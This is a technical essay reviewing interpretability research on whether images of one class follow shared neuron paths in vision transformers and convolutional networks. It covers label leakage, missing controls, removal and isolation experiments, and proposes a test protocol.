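In the earlier example, each layer's most common neuron appears independently in 60% of zebra paths, so only about 0.2% of paths (0.6¹²) contain all 12 of these neurons. The average path contains 7.2 of them, and only 8% of paths contain 10 or more. For half the paths to contain all 12, each neuron would have to appear in about 94% of paths.

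The search chooses each neuron based on the earlier ones, so the layers probably depend on one another. If they do, the share of images that follow the whole line could be anything from zero to 60%. Frequencies for separate layers cannot narrow this range, but complete paths are easy to count directly.

### The label problem

Wang and colleagues score each image by the probability of its own label, so all 50 zebra photographs have the target "zebra", while the truck photographs have a different one. Comparing zebra paths with truck paths therefore changes both the content of the image and the label whose probability is measured.

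This problem could be serious in layer 12. A neuron there affects the zebra score by its activation at the class token, multiplied by how far its value vector points in the "zebra" direction of the final linear map (ignoring normalisation). The second factor is the same for every image. Suppose two neurons, j and k, are equally active on every photograph in the dataset. Neuron j raises the zebra score by 3 and doesn't change the truck score, k does the reverse, and all other neurons have smaller effects. The search then selects j for every zebra photograph and k for every truck photograph. Agreement in this layer is perfect within each class and zero between them, even though both neurons behave identically on zebras and trucks.

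In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) analysed a closely related problem in methods that highlight the important parts of an input. If a method uses the correct label to choose what to highlight, its choice can reveal the label. They show that the highlighted parts can then predict the label better than the full input does. In one of their examples, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but leaving "denies" out of "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%.

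Predicting an image's class from its neuron path has the same weakness, because the search already used the class label to compute the path. Jethani and colleagues prove that using the model's predicted label instead prevents this leak on average. This would not help much in testing whether a path is shared, because ViT-B/16 classifies about 84% of validation images correctly, and most zebra photographs would still have "zebra" as their target.

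A better control is to score the same images for a different label. With two classes and two target labels, there are four comparisons. The numbers below are invented, and give the neurons shared by two images under two extreme hypotheses:

| Images | Target labels | If content decides | If the target decides |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two zebras | both "zebra" | 6 | 6 |
| Two zebras | "zebra" and "truck" | 6 | 1 |
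| A zebra and a truck | both "zebra" | 1 | 6 |
| A zebra and a truck | "zebra" and "truck" | 1 | 1 |

The usual comparison of classes covers only the first and last rows, where the two hypotheses make the same prediction, so telling them apart requires the middle rows, where their predictions differ. A real network will probably fall between the two, perhaps with content mattering more in early layers and the target in late ones, so it is best to report the comparison layer by layer.

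It is safer to measure a neuron's effect on the raw score of the target class, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The probability of "truck" for a zebra photograph is close to zero, and a neuron can raise it just by lowering the zebra score.

The two rival path criteria provide another check with little extra computation. One chooses the most active neuron in each layer, which doesn't require a label. The other, Influence Pattern, doesn't require one either, because the formula Wang and colleagues give for it ends at the last chosen neuron. If W also exceeds B for these paths, a shared target cannot be the reason. If W does not exceed B, a class-specific route might still exist, because these criteria select less influential neurons and could miss it.

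### Other explanations to rule out

In a small sample, W − B or the mutual information can be large by chance. Shuffling the class labels among the finished paths and recomputing every measure perhaps 1,000 times shows how large. This doesn't correct the label problem, because the search had already used the true labels.

Near-ties between neurons can make the search find different paths for trivial reasons. One way to estimate this noise is to compare each photograph with its mirror image. If the two share only 7 neurons, 6 shared neurons between different zebras is close to the most one could expect. Even when Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time, they found that it varied widely between inputs for the same task.

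*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a method for image models that found nearly identical circuits across 40 random seeds. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap exceeded 0.95 even for the least stable classes. This is good evidence that the method is reliable, but repeating a search with new seeds does not test whether different photographs of a class have the same circuit.

Two zebra photographs may activate the same neurons because they look alike, even in a network that has learned nothing. Running the test on an untrained network with random weights measures this effect. The effect seems to be real, since Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) found in *Modularity in Transformers* that part of a trained ViT's pattern of neuron overlap between categories also appears in an untrained one. The untrained network should also be tested with swapped labels. Its final linear map is random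 but fixed, so a shared target can create agreement there too.

Photographs of zebras may activate the same neurons because they share a background, such as grass. If the path depends on the zebra, moving the zebra to another background should leave the path mostly intact. Removing the zebra and filling in the gap, as Żukowska and colleagues do in their circuit searches, should change it. If the image without the zebra still shares as many neurons with other zebra photographs as the original did, the shared neurons reflect the background or the target label.

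A pattern found in a single trained network may be an accident of its random starting weights. Repeating the test on separately trained networks helps rule this out. Neuron 1,204 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 1,204 in another, so the comparison has to use summary measures such as W − B in each layer.

A result that appears only with the joint attribution score may be an artefact, because the score's cross terms can favour strongly active neurons. In Mahale's study, such choices changed where a circuit in GPT-2 appeared to be. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the usable settings, was that the circuit was mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it was in the late layers.

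### When a difference is real but unimportant

The 1,225 pairs in a class come from only 50 images, so they are not independent. One unusual image affects 49 pairs. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling the images and recomputing all the pairs. Mahale follows the same principle with circuits, resampling the analyses rather than the pairs.

Even a reliable difference may have no practical meaning. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a simple copying task with words from four frequency bands. They searched for circuits three times in each band and three times in a mixed control, using new examples each time. In every model, circuits from the same band were more similar than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Across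 the five models, the gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032, and no confidence interval included zero.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits could do. For each band, they took the edges that appeared only in its circuits and added them to a core that all conditions shared. Edges that performed a computation specific to rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. But each band's edges raised accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Adding the same number of random edges helped very little. The researchers concluded that the search had found different versions of one mechanism.

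One way to test whether a path is shared is to find neurons or edges that appear only for images of zebras and check whether they also help with trucks. The test needs a positive control, because a method that never finds specialisation would make paths look shared even when they aren't. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by direct intervention that the rules relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. For ViTs, a network built with separate routes could serve as the control.

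### A protocol

The following test is within reach of a small research group:

1. Choose 20 ImageNet classes in ten pairs of look-alikes, such as zebra and sorrel (a horse), and assign each class an unrelated partner as well, such as a truck. Use the 50 validation images of each class, and set aside those that the network misclassifies. Before computing any paths, write down the measures and the smallest W − B that will count as meaningful. One neuron out of 12 seems a reasonable minimum.
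2. Compute four paths per image with the exact zeroing score, applied to the raw class score. The targets are the image's own label, the look-alike's label, the unrelated partner's label, and one label from outside the 20 classes that is the same for every image. Record the runner-up in each layer too.
3. Compute own-label paths for a mirrored copy of each photograph, a copy with the object removed and a copy with the object on a new background.
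4. Repeat step 2 on an untrained ViT-B/16 and on two separately trained ones.
5. Find the paths for the original photographs by largest activation and by Influence Pattern.
6. Calculate W and B for each layer and for each combination of target labels. Predict classes only from the paths with the common target, so that the target cannot give away the answer. Use 40 images per class to learn the frequencies and 10 to test them, and rotate until every image has served as a test image.
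7. Compare the results with 1,000 shuffles of the class labels, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling images.

Steps 2 to 4 require at most 19,000 paths, each of which takes 36,864 forward passes. At an optimistic rate of a thousand passes per second, testing them all would take about eight days on one NVIDIA A40. Zeroing a neuron leaves all earlier layers unchanged, so a careful implementation could reuse their results and save roughly half of that time.

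The claim that every zebra photograph follows the same chain of neurons is the easiest to refute. One correctly classified zebra photograph with a different path is enough, as long as the difference is larger than those between the paths of photographs and their mirror images. The weaker claim that most zebra photographs follow one chain fails if the most common complete path covers less than half of them.

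The recurrence claim fails if the neurons that appear most often in the paths of 40 zebra images rarely reappear in the paths of the other 10. Testing the stronger claim, that these neurons are specific to zebras, requires comparing zebra and truck photographs that are both scored for "zebra". If the truck photographs share as many neurons with zebra photographs as zebra photographs share with one another, the apparent specificity comes from the label. If they share fewer, but the gap is no larger than in an untrained network, the apparent specificity probably comes from the pixels.

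To test the sufficiency claim, one would use the 40 images to choose a fixed set of neurons, disable the rest, and measure accuracy on held-out zebras and on other classes. The other classes are needed because a network that labels every image "zebra" would pass a test on zebras alone. If accuracy falls sharply, that set is not sufficient, but a better-chosen set of the same size might be. The general claim would become implausible only if several selection methods failed at every size well below that of the full network.

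## Counts of which neurons recur within a class

Researchers compared the paths of different classes several years before the neuron-path study, mostly in convolutional networks. Many of these older networks have no residual stream, so each layer depends only on the one before it and a path can be an actual chain. The studies differ considerably in what they count, which affects how much we can learn from them about sharing.

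### Paths in convolutional networks

Dai, Tan and Zhan (2017), in *Understanding the Feedforward Artificial Neural Network Model*, worked out one pathway per digit in two small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used the networks' weights rather than images. For the digit 3, they started at its output unit, took that unit's incoming weights as the ideal activations of the layer below, ignored the negative ones, and repeated the step layer by layer. They assumed that images of a 3 would follow this pathway but did not check this for individual images.

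The test was an indirect one, checking whether the networks confuse digits whose pathways are close together. On 70,000 digits with added noise, about 81% of each network's errors went to one of the four digits with the closest pathways, compared with 44% if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. This result depends on counting the four closest digits. In the convolutional network, 1,391 of the 2,909 errors were 1s labelled as 8s, and 8 has the fourth-closest pathway to 1. If we count only the three closest digits, the paper's error tables give about 30% for this network and 38% for the other, compared with 33% for an even spread.

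A year later, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, found a separate path for every image. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the neuron-path study.) They used VGG-16, a convolutional network, and gave each channel a gate λ, a number that multiplies the channel's output. For each photograph, they adjusted the gates over 30 steps to minimise

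−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + 0.05 Σ |λ|

where p stands for the network's original class probabilities and q for its probabilities with the gates in place. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones, and the second pushes gates towards zero. On average, 13.5% of the channels were enough to preserve the network's top answer. The method doesn't need the correct label, although it does aim at the network's own answer.

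One study grouped all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by their gates at a single layer and checked how well the groups matched the classes. The match was better at deeper layers on three standard measures. This is evidence that images of a class share neurons, because the groups can match the classes only if gates are more similar within a class than between classes.

The gates also varied a lot within a class. Wang, Su and colleagues grouped photographs of the tench, a fish, by their gates in all layers. One group showed the fish horizontally from the side, another showed squatting anglers holding it, and a third contained awkward cases, including a photograph turned on its side. For 100 classes, they asked online workers to compare groupings by gates with groupings by the network's activations at its last pooling layer. The workers found the gate groupings more consistent in 52% of cases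 and the activation groupings more consistent in 22%. If ViTs behave similarly, the distant herd of zebras and the close-up of a head may well have different typical paths.

They then made tiny changes to a photograph of a tabby cat so that the network labelled it "car wheel". In the early layers, the gates still resembled those of the original photograph, but in the later layers they resembled those of real car wheels. Since the image had hardly changed, the late gates reflected the network's answer rather than anything a person could see. This is partly because the method chooses gates that reproduce that answer. When the false label was "tiger cat", the gates barely diverged from those of the original, because the two classes already shared much of their paths.

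*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) replaced the optimisation with a direct calculation. The method starts at the output unit for the predicted class and finds the smallest set of inputs that supplies at least half of that unit's value. It then repeats this for each neuron in that set, back to the first layer. The result is the image's path, and the path of a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images.

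In LeNet, a small network for digits, the average Jaccard similarity between the paths of two classes was about 0.5. The digit 1 had the most distinctive path, with an average similarity of about 0.35, while 5 and 8 had the highest averages, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues describe the overall average as 50% common and 50% distinctive paths, which is true of the union of the two paths. But two paths of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 share two-thirds of their connections.

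Unions also hide how much images of the same class differ, because a connection that one training image uses counts as much as one that every image uses. Suppose each image of a 3 uses 10 connections picked at random from a pool of 100. After a few thousand images, the union contains the whole pool. The class path then includes every connection that a new image of a 3 uses, even though two such images share only one connection on average. This saturation could partly explain why Qiu and colleagues found that nearly all the connections in a new digit's path were already in the path of its class.

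For ImageNet, they merged the class paths of ResNet-50 one by one and measured the share of the network's connections that the union covered. This share grew quickly over the first 50 or so classes and more slowly after that. They attribute the slowdown to ImageNet's hierarchy, in which many classes belong to the same broader category. However, growth would also slow without a hierarchy. If each class path contained an independent random fraction p of some pool of connections, k classes would cover 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of the pool on average, which also rises quickly and then flattens. To detect the hierarchy, one would have to merge similar classes and unrelated classes separately and compare the two curves.

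*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) cites earlier reports that inputs of the same class activate substantially overlapping sets of neurons, and that critical paths differ between classes. Lyu, Pang and Wang tested the difference between classes statistically in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024). They used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and traced how each pixel's influence spreads through the filters. An image's "main pathway" consists of the channel in each layer that receives the largest area of the image.

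One plot shows the main pathways of six frog images, which coincided at some shallow layers, and another shows those of ten images from ten different classes, which did not. The two plots are hard to compare because six images are more likely than ten to share a channel by chance. If 80% of all images had the same main channel in some layer, whatever their class, six random images would all have it 26% of the time and ten would all have it 11% of the time. One of the channels shared by the frog images seemed to correspond to the background.

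The statistical test used 60 images, six from each class, and compared the variation between classes with the variation within them. It gave F = 2.98, above the 5% threshold of 2.08. Class therefore accounted for about 35% of the variance, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The classes probably did differ, but modestly. I think this is weak evidence about the network's own computation, because the method adds 1 to every filter weight before tracing the pixels. Trained weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the traced pathways may reflect little of what the filters have learned.

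Lyu and colleagues also altered images to change their labels, and their results fit poorly with the car-wheel example. Across 400 cases, altering an image moved its pathways further from those of a real image of its new class. Whether images with the same label look alike inside a network evidently depends on the method used to describe the network's internals.

### The class analysis of ViTs

Wang and colleagues made a similar count for ViTs, using the neuron paths of the 50 validation images in each class. They show the counts as violin plots, with layers on the horizontal axis and neuron numbers on the vertical axis. The shape for a layer is wider where more paths include a neuron. The main text has plots for four classes in ViT-B/16, and an appendix has more for all four networks in the study. These plots are the evidence that the paths of a class favour certain neurons at most layers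 of ViT-B/16. However, exact frequencies are difficult to read from them, because violin plots usually smooth neighbouring values together, and neurons with neighbouring numbers are not particularly related. A bulge could therefore be one neuron that appears in 30 paths or several that each appear in a few.

Wang and colleagues write that the favoured neurons appear with "significantly higher frequency", but they report no significance test. Even if a test showed that these neurons appear more often than chance, that would mean little. Comparing their frequency across classes would be more useful, but the four plots allow only a rough check by eye.

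To compare classes, they built a "neuron utilisation matrix" for each class c, with one row per layer and one column per neuron:

M_c(l, i) = (number of images in c whose path has neuron i in layer l) / 50

The similarity of classes a and b is the cosine of the angle between their matrices, treated as long vectors:

s(a, b) = (M_a · M_b) / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖)

The numerator of this formula is exactly B, the between-class agreement from the previous section. If we pick one image at random from each class, the probability that both paths have neuron i in layer l is M_a(l, i) × M_b(l, i). Summing this product over all neurons and layers gives the expected number of layers in which the two paths agree.

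The bottom of the fraction contains the within-class agreement, W. The squared length of M_a is the expected agreement between two images drawn from class a when the same image can come up twice. That happens one time in 50, and an image agrees with itself in all 12 layers, so

‖M_a‖² = 0.98 W + 0.24

If both classes have the same W, their similarity is

s = B / (0.98 W + 0.24)

Wang and colleagues could thus have compared W with B, but they report neither. The similarity can't replace them. Even if paths are not class-specific at all, so that B = W, the similarity is 0.96 when two images agree in four layers on average but only 0.68 when they agree in half a layer. A value of 0.68 might therefore seem to show that two classes use different neurons when it only reflects the small number of images.

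The finding that similar classes have similar paths rests on selected examples. For ViT-B/16, Wang and colleagues picked three classes at random, ranked the other classes by path similarity to each, and showed samples from the top and bottom 5%. Classes in the top group tended to resemble the chosen class in meaning, while those in the bottom group did not. An appendix gives more examples for all four networks. Picking the three classes at random reduces the risk of cherry-picking, but examples from the two extremes do not show how strong the relationship is across the middle 90%.

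A proper test would need little computation, because the similarities already exist for all 499,500 pairs of classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so one could correlate path similarity with closeness in WordNet and repeat this many times with the class names shuffled. I suspect the correlation would be clearly positive.

Part of the overlap between classes could come from the labels, as in any comparison of paths scored for different labels. Vilas and colleagues found that the value vector of a single late feed-forward neuron may raise the scores of several related classes. A neuron that raises both "zebra" and "sorrel" can score highly for either label, even if the two sets of photographs activate it for different reasons.

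### A supervised ViT and a masked autoencoder

Results for ViT-B/16 may not hold for other ViTs, even those with nearly the same design. In the comparison that led Wang and colleagues to the joint score, the layers that contained many of the images' top five neurons in ViT-B/16 contained few in MAE-B/16, the masked autoencoder. Both networks finished training on labelled ImageNet photographs, but only ViT-B/16 used labels throughout. Wang and colleagues plot the results for the two networks but do not quantify the difference or repeat the comparison with separately trained copies.

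The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because five neurons are a very small sample from the top of a ranking of 36,864. Suppose the best neurons in one network score 0.020 in the late layers and 0.018 in the early layers. All five could then come from the late layers. If a second network had these two values reversed, all five could come from the early layers, although the two networks would distribute their influence in much the same way. Adding up the attribution in each layer would show whether this happened.

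Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of network arrange their features in a similar order. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared a supervised ViT, a masked autoencoder and two other ViTs, each with 12 layers. In all four, units for colours were most common in the first layer, and units for objects and living things became common in later layers. The masked autoencoder had the fewest distinct concepts and emphasised textures and materials more strongly. These accounted for almost half of the labelled units in its middle layers. This autoencoder had only its initial training, so it is not quite the network that Wang and colleagues studied. Still, it seems possible for two ViTs to have similar features at similar depths but differ in which features most affect the answer.

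### The depth at which classes separate

If early layers mostly detect colours and textures, images of zebras and trucks should activate many of the same neurons there and fewer in later layers. Dorszewski and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what the units at each depth respond to. They used CLIP-Dissect, which finds the images that activate a unit most and picks the word that best fits them. With about 113,000 images and a list of 20,000 common English words, they obtained labels they considered reliable for roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer.

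The units that Dorszewski and colleagues labeled are the 768 outputs of a feed-forward block, not the neurons of a neuron path. Each output combines contributions from all 3,072 neurons inside the block. The labels describe what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the class scores. Dorszewski and colleagues also did not measure whether images of one class activate the same units.

Even so, they found more units per concept in early layers than in late ones. Early layers had fewer than 100 distinct concepts and late layers had about twice as many, while the number of labelled units was similar throughout. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 units had the label "green", whereas most concepts in late layers appeared only once or twice. If the hidden neurons are similarly repetitive, two photographs with grass in them could have different top neurons in layer 1 that do nearly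 the same job. Path counts would then understate how much the early computation has in common. Late layers have fewer near-duplicates, so a difference between two paths there is more likely to reflect a difference in computation.

Vilas and colleagues instead measured how often a block's output ranks as a better match for the correct class than its input does, using five images per class. For feed-forward blocks, this share peaked in or near the second-to-last block and was below chance elsewhere. They then checked whether the correct class was among the five classes that each neuron's value vector matches best, for the five most active neurons at each position. These matches also peaked near the second-to-last block, and they were more common for images that the network classified correctly.

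In the second-to-last feed-forward blocks, the block's top class matched the top class of one of its five most active neurons in 50% to 70% of cases. A few neurons can therefore largely determine what such a block contributes, so it is a promising place to look for neurons that images of the same class share. The exception was a ViT that averages all patches at the end instead of reading the class token, which showed little of this pattern. Vilas and colleagues suggest that it may spread class information over many value vectors. For that design, one neuron per layer could be a poor summary even in the late layers.

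The third piece of evidence concerns groups of neurons. *ReMem* measures the "expertness" of a feed-forward block. The method divides the neurons into k groups and the images into k matching groups, in the way that puts as much activation as possible into the matched pairs:

expertness = (squared activation within matched groups) / (total squared activation)

An expertness of 1 would mean that each group of images activates only its own neurons. With k equal groups and no structure in the activations, expertness would be about 1/k. The top blocks had higher expertness in ViTs with stronger pretraining, and expertness often peaked just below the topmost block, much as Vilas and colleagues found.

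These groups may not correspond to classes. The researchers set k to the number of classes, so the method would produce that many groups whether or not they matched the labels. For example, one group might contain animals on grass and another animals on snow. Comparing the image groups with the class labels, as Wang, Su and colleagues did for their gates, would show whether they match.

High expertness would also help explain how the network could come to represent two very different zebra photographs similarly. If both photographs activate the same few neurons, the block adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream for each. Differences from earlier layers remain in the stream but make up a smaller part of it.

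Together, these studies suggest that class-specific sharing should be weak in the early layers and strongest around layers 9 to 11 of a 12-layer ViT. Measuring W − B for each layer would test this directly, but none of the studies reports it. This would take little extra work, because each row of the utilisation matrix covers one layer, and W and B can be calculated from a single row in the same way as above.

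### What a count leaves out

Counts don't measure the size of a neuron's effect. Suppose that removing the top neuron in layer 3 would lower the probability of "zebra" by 0.001, and removing the top neuron in layer 11 would lower it by 0.2. If each neuron ranked first in its layer for all 50 zebra images, both would have a count of 50 and look equally important in a frequency plot.

The counts can also understate a neuron's importance. If one neuron always has an effect of 0.20 and another in the same layer always has an effect of 0.19, their counts after 50 zebra photographs are 50 and 0. The plot would leave out the second neuron, even though it may matter almost as much to every photograph.

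Removing a neuron with a high count and a large score may not change the final label. If the network labels a photograph "zebra" with 95% probability, that probability can fall by 20 percentage points and the label will still be "zebra". Removing a neuron that is common in zebra paths might also harm the classification of truck images just as much, and counting only on zebra images would not detect this.

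Activation counts are less direct evidence of cause, because an active neuron may have no effect on the answer. *ReMem* reports a result consistent with this concern. Removing the top feed-forward blocks, whose neurons divide most clearly into groups, and then fine-tuning the network made its outputs keep much more information about the individual image, with a comparatively small loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning may have let other layers compensate for the missing blocks, so this does not show that the original network made no use of them.

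Wang, Su and colleagues intervened on their paths by switching off, for each image, the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates (0.13% of all channels). Accuracy fell by 34 percentage points, so those channels mattered for the images they came from. But each image lost its own set of channels, so the experiment did not test whether recognizing a class depends on the channels that recur across its images.

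## Experiments that remove or isolate class neurons

An experimenter can test whether the neurons that recur in zebra paths matter for recognizing zebras by removing or isolating them. Removal means switching them off and checking what the network then gets wrong, which tests whether the network needs them. Isolation means switching everything else off and checking what the network still gets right, which tests whether they are enough. A set of neurons can pass either test and fail the other.

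### Removing the path of a single image

Wang and colleagues found the neuron path of each ImageNet validation image, set its neurons to zero and classified the image again. They repeated this with paths chosen by the two rival criteria. Accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Network | Largest activation | Influence Pattern | Joint attribution score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
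| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

The 12 neurons of a path make up 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in ViT-B/16, so a loss of 2.40 points is notable for such a small intervention. The column for largest activation is a partial control. Silencing the most active neuron in every layer changed almost nothing in the three supervised ViTs, so high activation alone does not explain the losses in the last column.

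Wang and colleagues also doubled the activations of the chosen neurons, which raised accuracy by between 2.04 percentage points (ViT-B/16) and 7.28 (MAE-B/16). Much of this gain comes from using the correct labels to choose the neurons. Accuracy can rise only through images that the network originally got wrong, and for those images the search looked for neurons that favour the correct answer, so doubling them pushes the network towards that answer.

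MAE-B/16 lost by far the most accuracy, although its paths had the lowest mean score, 0.0095. The score is meant to measure how much removing a path lowers the probability of the correct label, so this mean implies an average drop of about one percentage point. A drop that small could hardly change the label of a quarter of the images, so the score probably misses most of the effect in this network.

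One possible explanation is that MAE-B/16 has a few neurons that are strongly active for nearly every image. Later layers would then depend on these neurons' usual values, so setting them to zero would disrupt the processing of both zebra and truck images. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over many images, instead of with zero, would test this.

The table as a whole provides little evidence about classes because the experiment removed each image's own path, as in the earlier experiment with gates. A class-level experiment would remove one fixed set of neurons for every image, such as the most common neurons in the frequency plots for zebras, and compare how much performance drops on images of zebras, sorrels and trucks.

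The experiment also lacks a comparison with random neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* includes one. In four convolutional networks, zeroing all the neurons in an image's circuits lowered the average raw class score from 18.2 to 9.6, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.9. The search for these circuits starts from neurons that are unusually active for the image and needs no label, so a shared target cannot explain the difference. Random neurons are a fairly weak baseline, though, because many are inactive for a given image and silencing them changes little. The circuits are also found for individual images, not for whole classes.

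### Removing the neurons of a superclass

Pochinkov and colleagues did remove one fixed set of neurons for all images. They used a ViT-Base fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 superclasses such as fish, insects and reptiles. They scored each feed-forward neuron for each superclass by comparing two averages:

score = (mean size of activation on the superclass) / (mean size of activation on CIFAR-100 as a whole)

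They then removed the neurons with the highest scores until accuracy on the superclass had fallen by a target amount. The printed formula has the fraction upside down, which would select the neurons least active for the superclass. This is presumably a mistake, since the paper describes the selected neurons as the relevant ones. The score depends only on activations, so it avoids a problem with the joint attribution score, which measures influence on a different label for each class.

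With a target drop of 50%, the damage extended to related superclasses. The neurons for insects overlapped considerably with those for other invertebrates, and accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together. Removing the neurons of one superclass could harm a second more than removing the second's neurons harmed the first. Differences in the number of neurons removed may explain some of this asymmetry. The average set contained 12.5% of the neurons, or about 4,600, but the sizes varied widely.

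When the target was an 80% drop in accuracy, the removals became much less selective. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that the attention layers, which they did not alter, still provided a strong signal about the class. If so, lowering accuracy further requires removing many more neurons, including some used for unrelated classes.

Some of the damage to other superclasses may not be due to shared neurons. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) replaced the activations of a random 10% of the internal units in DeiT-III, another ViT, with their averages, and the network kept only 76% of its accuracy. Those units included parts of the attention blocks, so the results are not exactly comparable. But this suggests that removing an eighth of the neurons could do considerable harm however they were chosen. Pochinkov and colleagues did not measure that harm by removing random sets of the same size.

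*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model, found that removing neurons specific to a class had a clearer effect on that class than removing random neurons did. Removal sometimes improved accuracy, as it did for country and pop in a test on musical genres.

Pochinkov and colleagues also measured what share of one superclass's neurons belonged to the set for another. Two unrelated random sets of average size would share about 12.5%. An untrained copy of the model showed a similar pattern of overlaps, which they see as support for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain useful parts that training refines.

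A simpler explanation for the overlaps is that the photographs look alike, since both fish and aquatic mammals appear in blue water. The changes during training are therefore more informative than the overlaps themselves. The most extreme overlaps shrank, while some related superclasses that had shared few neurons came to share many more, most clearly CIFAR-100's "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2". Similar pixels cannot easily explain that increase, but the evidence comes from one untrained network and relies mostly on comparing heat maps by eye.

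A further analysis divided the 3,072 neurons in each layer into 96 equal groups with similar input weights, so that the neurons in a group respond to similar patterns. The neurons of a superclass fell into fewer groups in the trained network than in the untrained one, and the difference was largest in the early layers. This could be consistent with the evidence that classes separate late, because early neurons for "people" could cluster by responding to similar colours and textures, which need not be specific to people.

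### Keeping only the neurons of a class

For their isolation experiment, Wang and colleagues built a set of neurons for each ImageNet class. They randomly chose 40 of the class's 50 validation images and recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer for each image. The set consisted of the five neurons that appeared most often in each layer. They then classified the remaining 10 images with all feed-forward neurons outside the set held at zero.

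Such a set contains 60 neurons, or 0.16% of the total in a 12-layer ViT-Base. Average accuracy was 54.1%. Choosing the neurons by activation instead gave an average accuracy of 53.2%.

The small gap between these two figures is surprising. In the removal experiment, silencing the most active neurons barely affected the supervised ViTs, while silencing those with a high joint score clearly harmed them. If the isolation experiment measured how well a set of neurons can perform the network's task, the two kinds of neurons should have differed more. The sets differ from those in the removal experiment because they contain five neurons per layer and come from many images. Still, the result suggests that something other than the choice of neurons accounts for most of the 54.1%.

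The results for shorter paths support the same conclusion. Sets covering only six layers gave 52.1% accuracy, and sets covering nine gave 52.7%. Wang and colleagues do not specify what they did with the neurons in the remaining layers. If those neurons had stayed active, a six-layer set would have left about 18,000 other neurons working, and accuracy should have been far higher than with the full set. They were therefore probably zeroed too. In that case, going from 30 neurons to 60 added only two points, and it would be useful to know the accuracy with no neurons at all.

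The attention blocks remained intact throughout. They hold about 28 million of the 86 million parameters in a ViT-Base, so even a fair success would show only that 60 neurons together with all of the attention blocks are enough to recognize a class.

The paper also reports 67.7% accuracy after pruning, in a comparison with ViT-Slim, a compression method that reached 9.96% under the same restriction to feed-forward blocks. Wang and colleagues used the same split of 40 and 10 images for this comparison but do not state the network, the number of neurons kept or the share of the others set to zero. They report that keeping five neurons per layer worked better than keeping more. If this is also true when all the other neurons are set to zero, the 67.7% must come from a different network or from zeroing only some of the others. They did test versions that zeroed a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the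 other neurons. The two figures are therefore compatible, but 54.1% is the one that applies to a network reduced to its class neurons.

Wang and colleagues conclude that most neurons are redundant or even harmful, partly because accuracy declined when they kept more than five per layer. The decline could also have occurred because the five most frequent neurons may favour the class most strongly, and adding others may bring back support for competing classes. A larger set would then be closer to the original network but still score worse on a test that requires only one answer.

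### A test with the answer built in

The 54.1% accuracy depends on the experimenter knowing each image's class before choosing the reduced network to classify it. A zebra photograph, for example, goes through the zebra network, which would score 100% if it labelled every image "zebra". The 54.1% is unimpressive by comparison, and the usual chance level of 0.1% for 1,000 classes does not apply.

Testing on 10 held-out images guards against choosing neurons that happen to suit the 40 images used in the search, but it does not solve this problem, because the class of each held-out image is still known in advance.

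Neurons j and k from the discussion of labels show how a reduced network can favour its own class. On every photograph, j adds 3 to the zebra score and k adds 3 to the truck score. In the full network these additions cancel out, so the label depends on other evidence. Suppose that evidence puts the correct class ahead by 2. If we keep j and zero k, the zebra score is higher by 5 on zebra photographs and by 1 on truck photographs, so the reduced network labels them all "zebra". If we keep k and zero j, it labels them all "truck". Both reduced networks have perfect class-only accuracy, but neither can distinguish zebras from trucks, which the full network did without error.

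Even a less extreme bias can inflate the results in a real ViT. It may also be part of the reason some reduced networks, such as the certified circuits mentioned earlier, outperform the full network on their own class.

At least four controls are missing from the experiment. One is to run other classes' images through the zebra network. The others keep the zebra photographs but replace the zebra neurons with another class's neurons, with random neurons, or with none, which leaves attention to work alone. The following invented figures give the percentage of photographs labelled "zebra" under three extreme hypotheses:

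| Neurons kept | Photographs | Neurons recognise zebras | Neurons favour "zebra" for any image | Attention does the work |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zebra set | Zebras | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Zebra set | Trucks | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Truck set | Zebras | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Random set | Zebras | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| None | Zebras | 0 | 0 | 54 |

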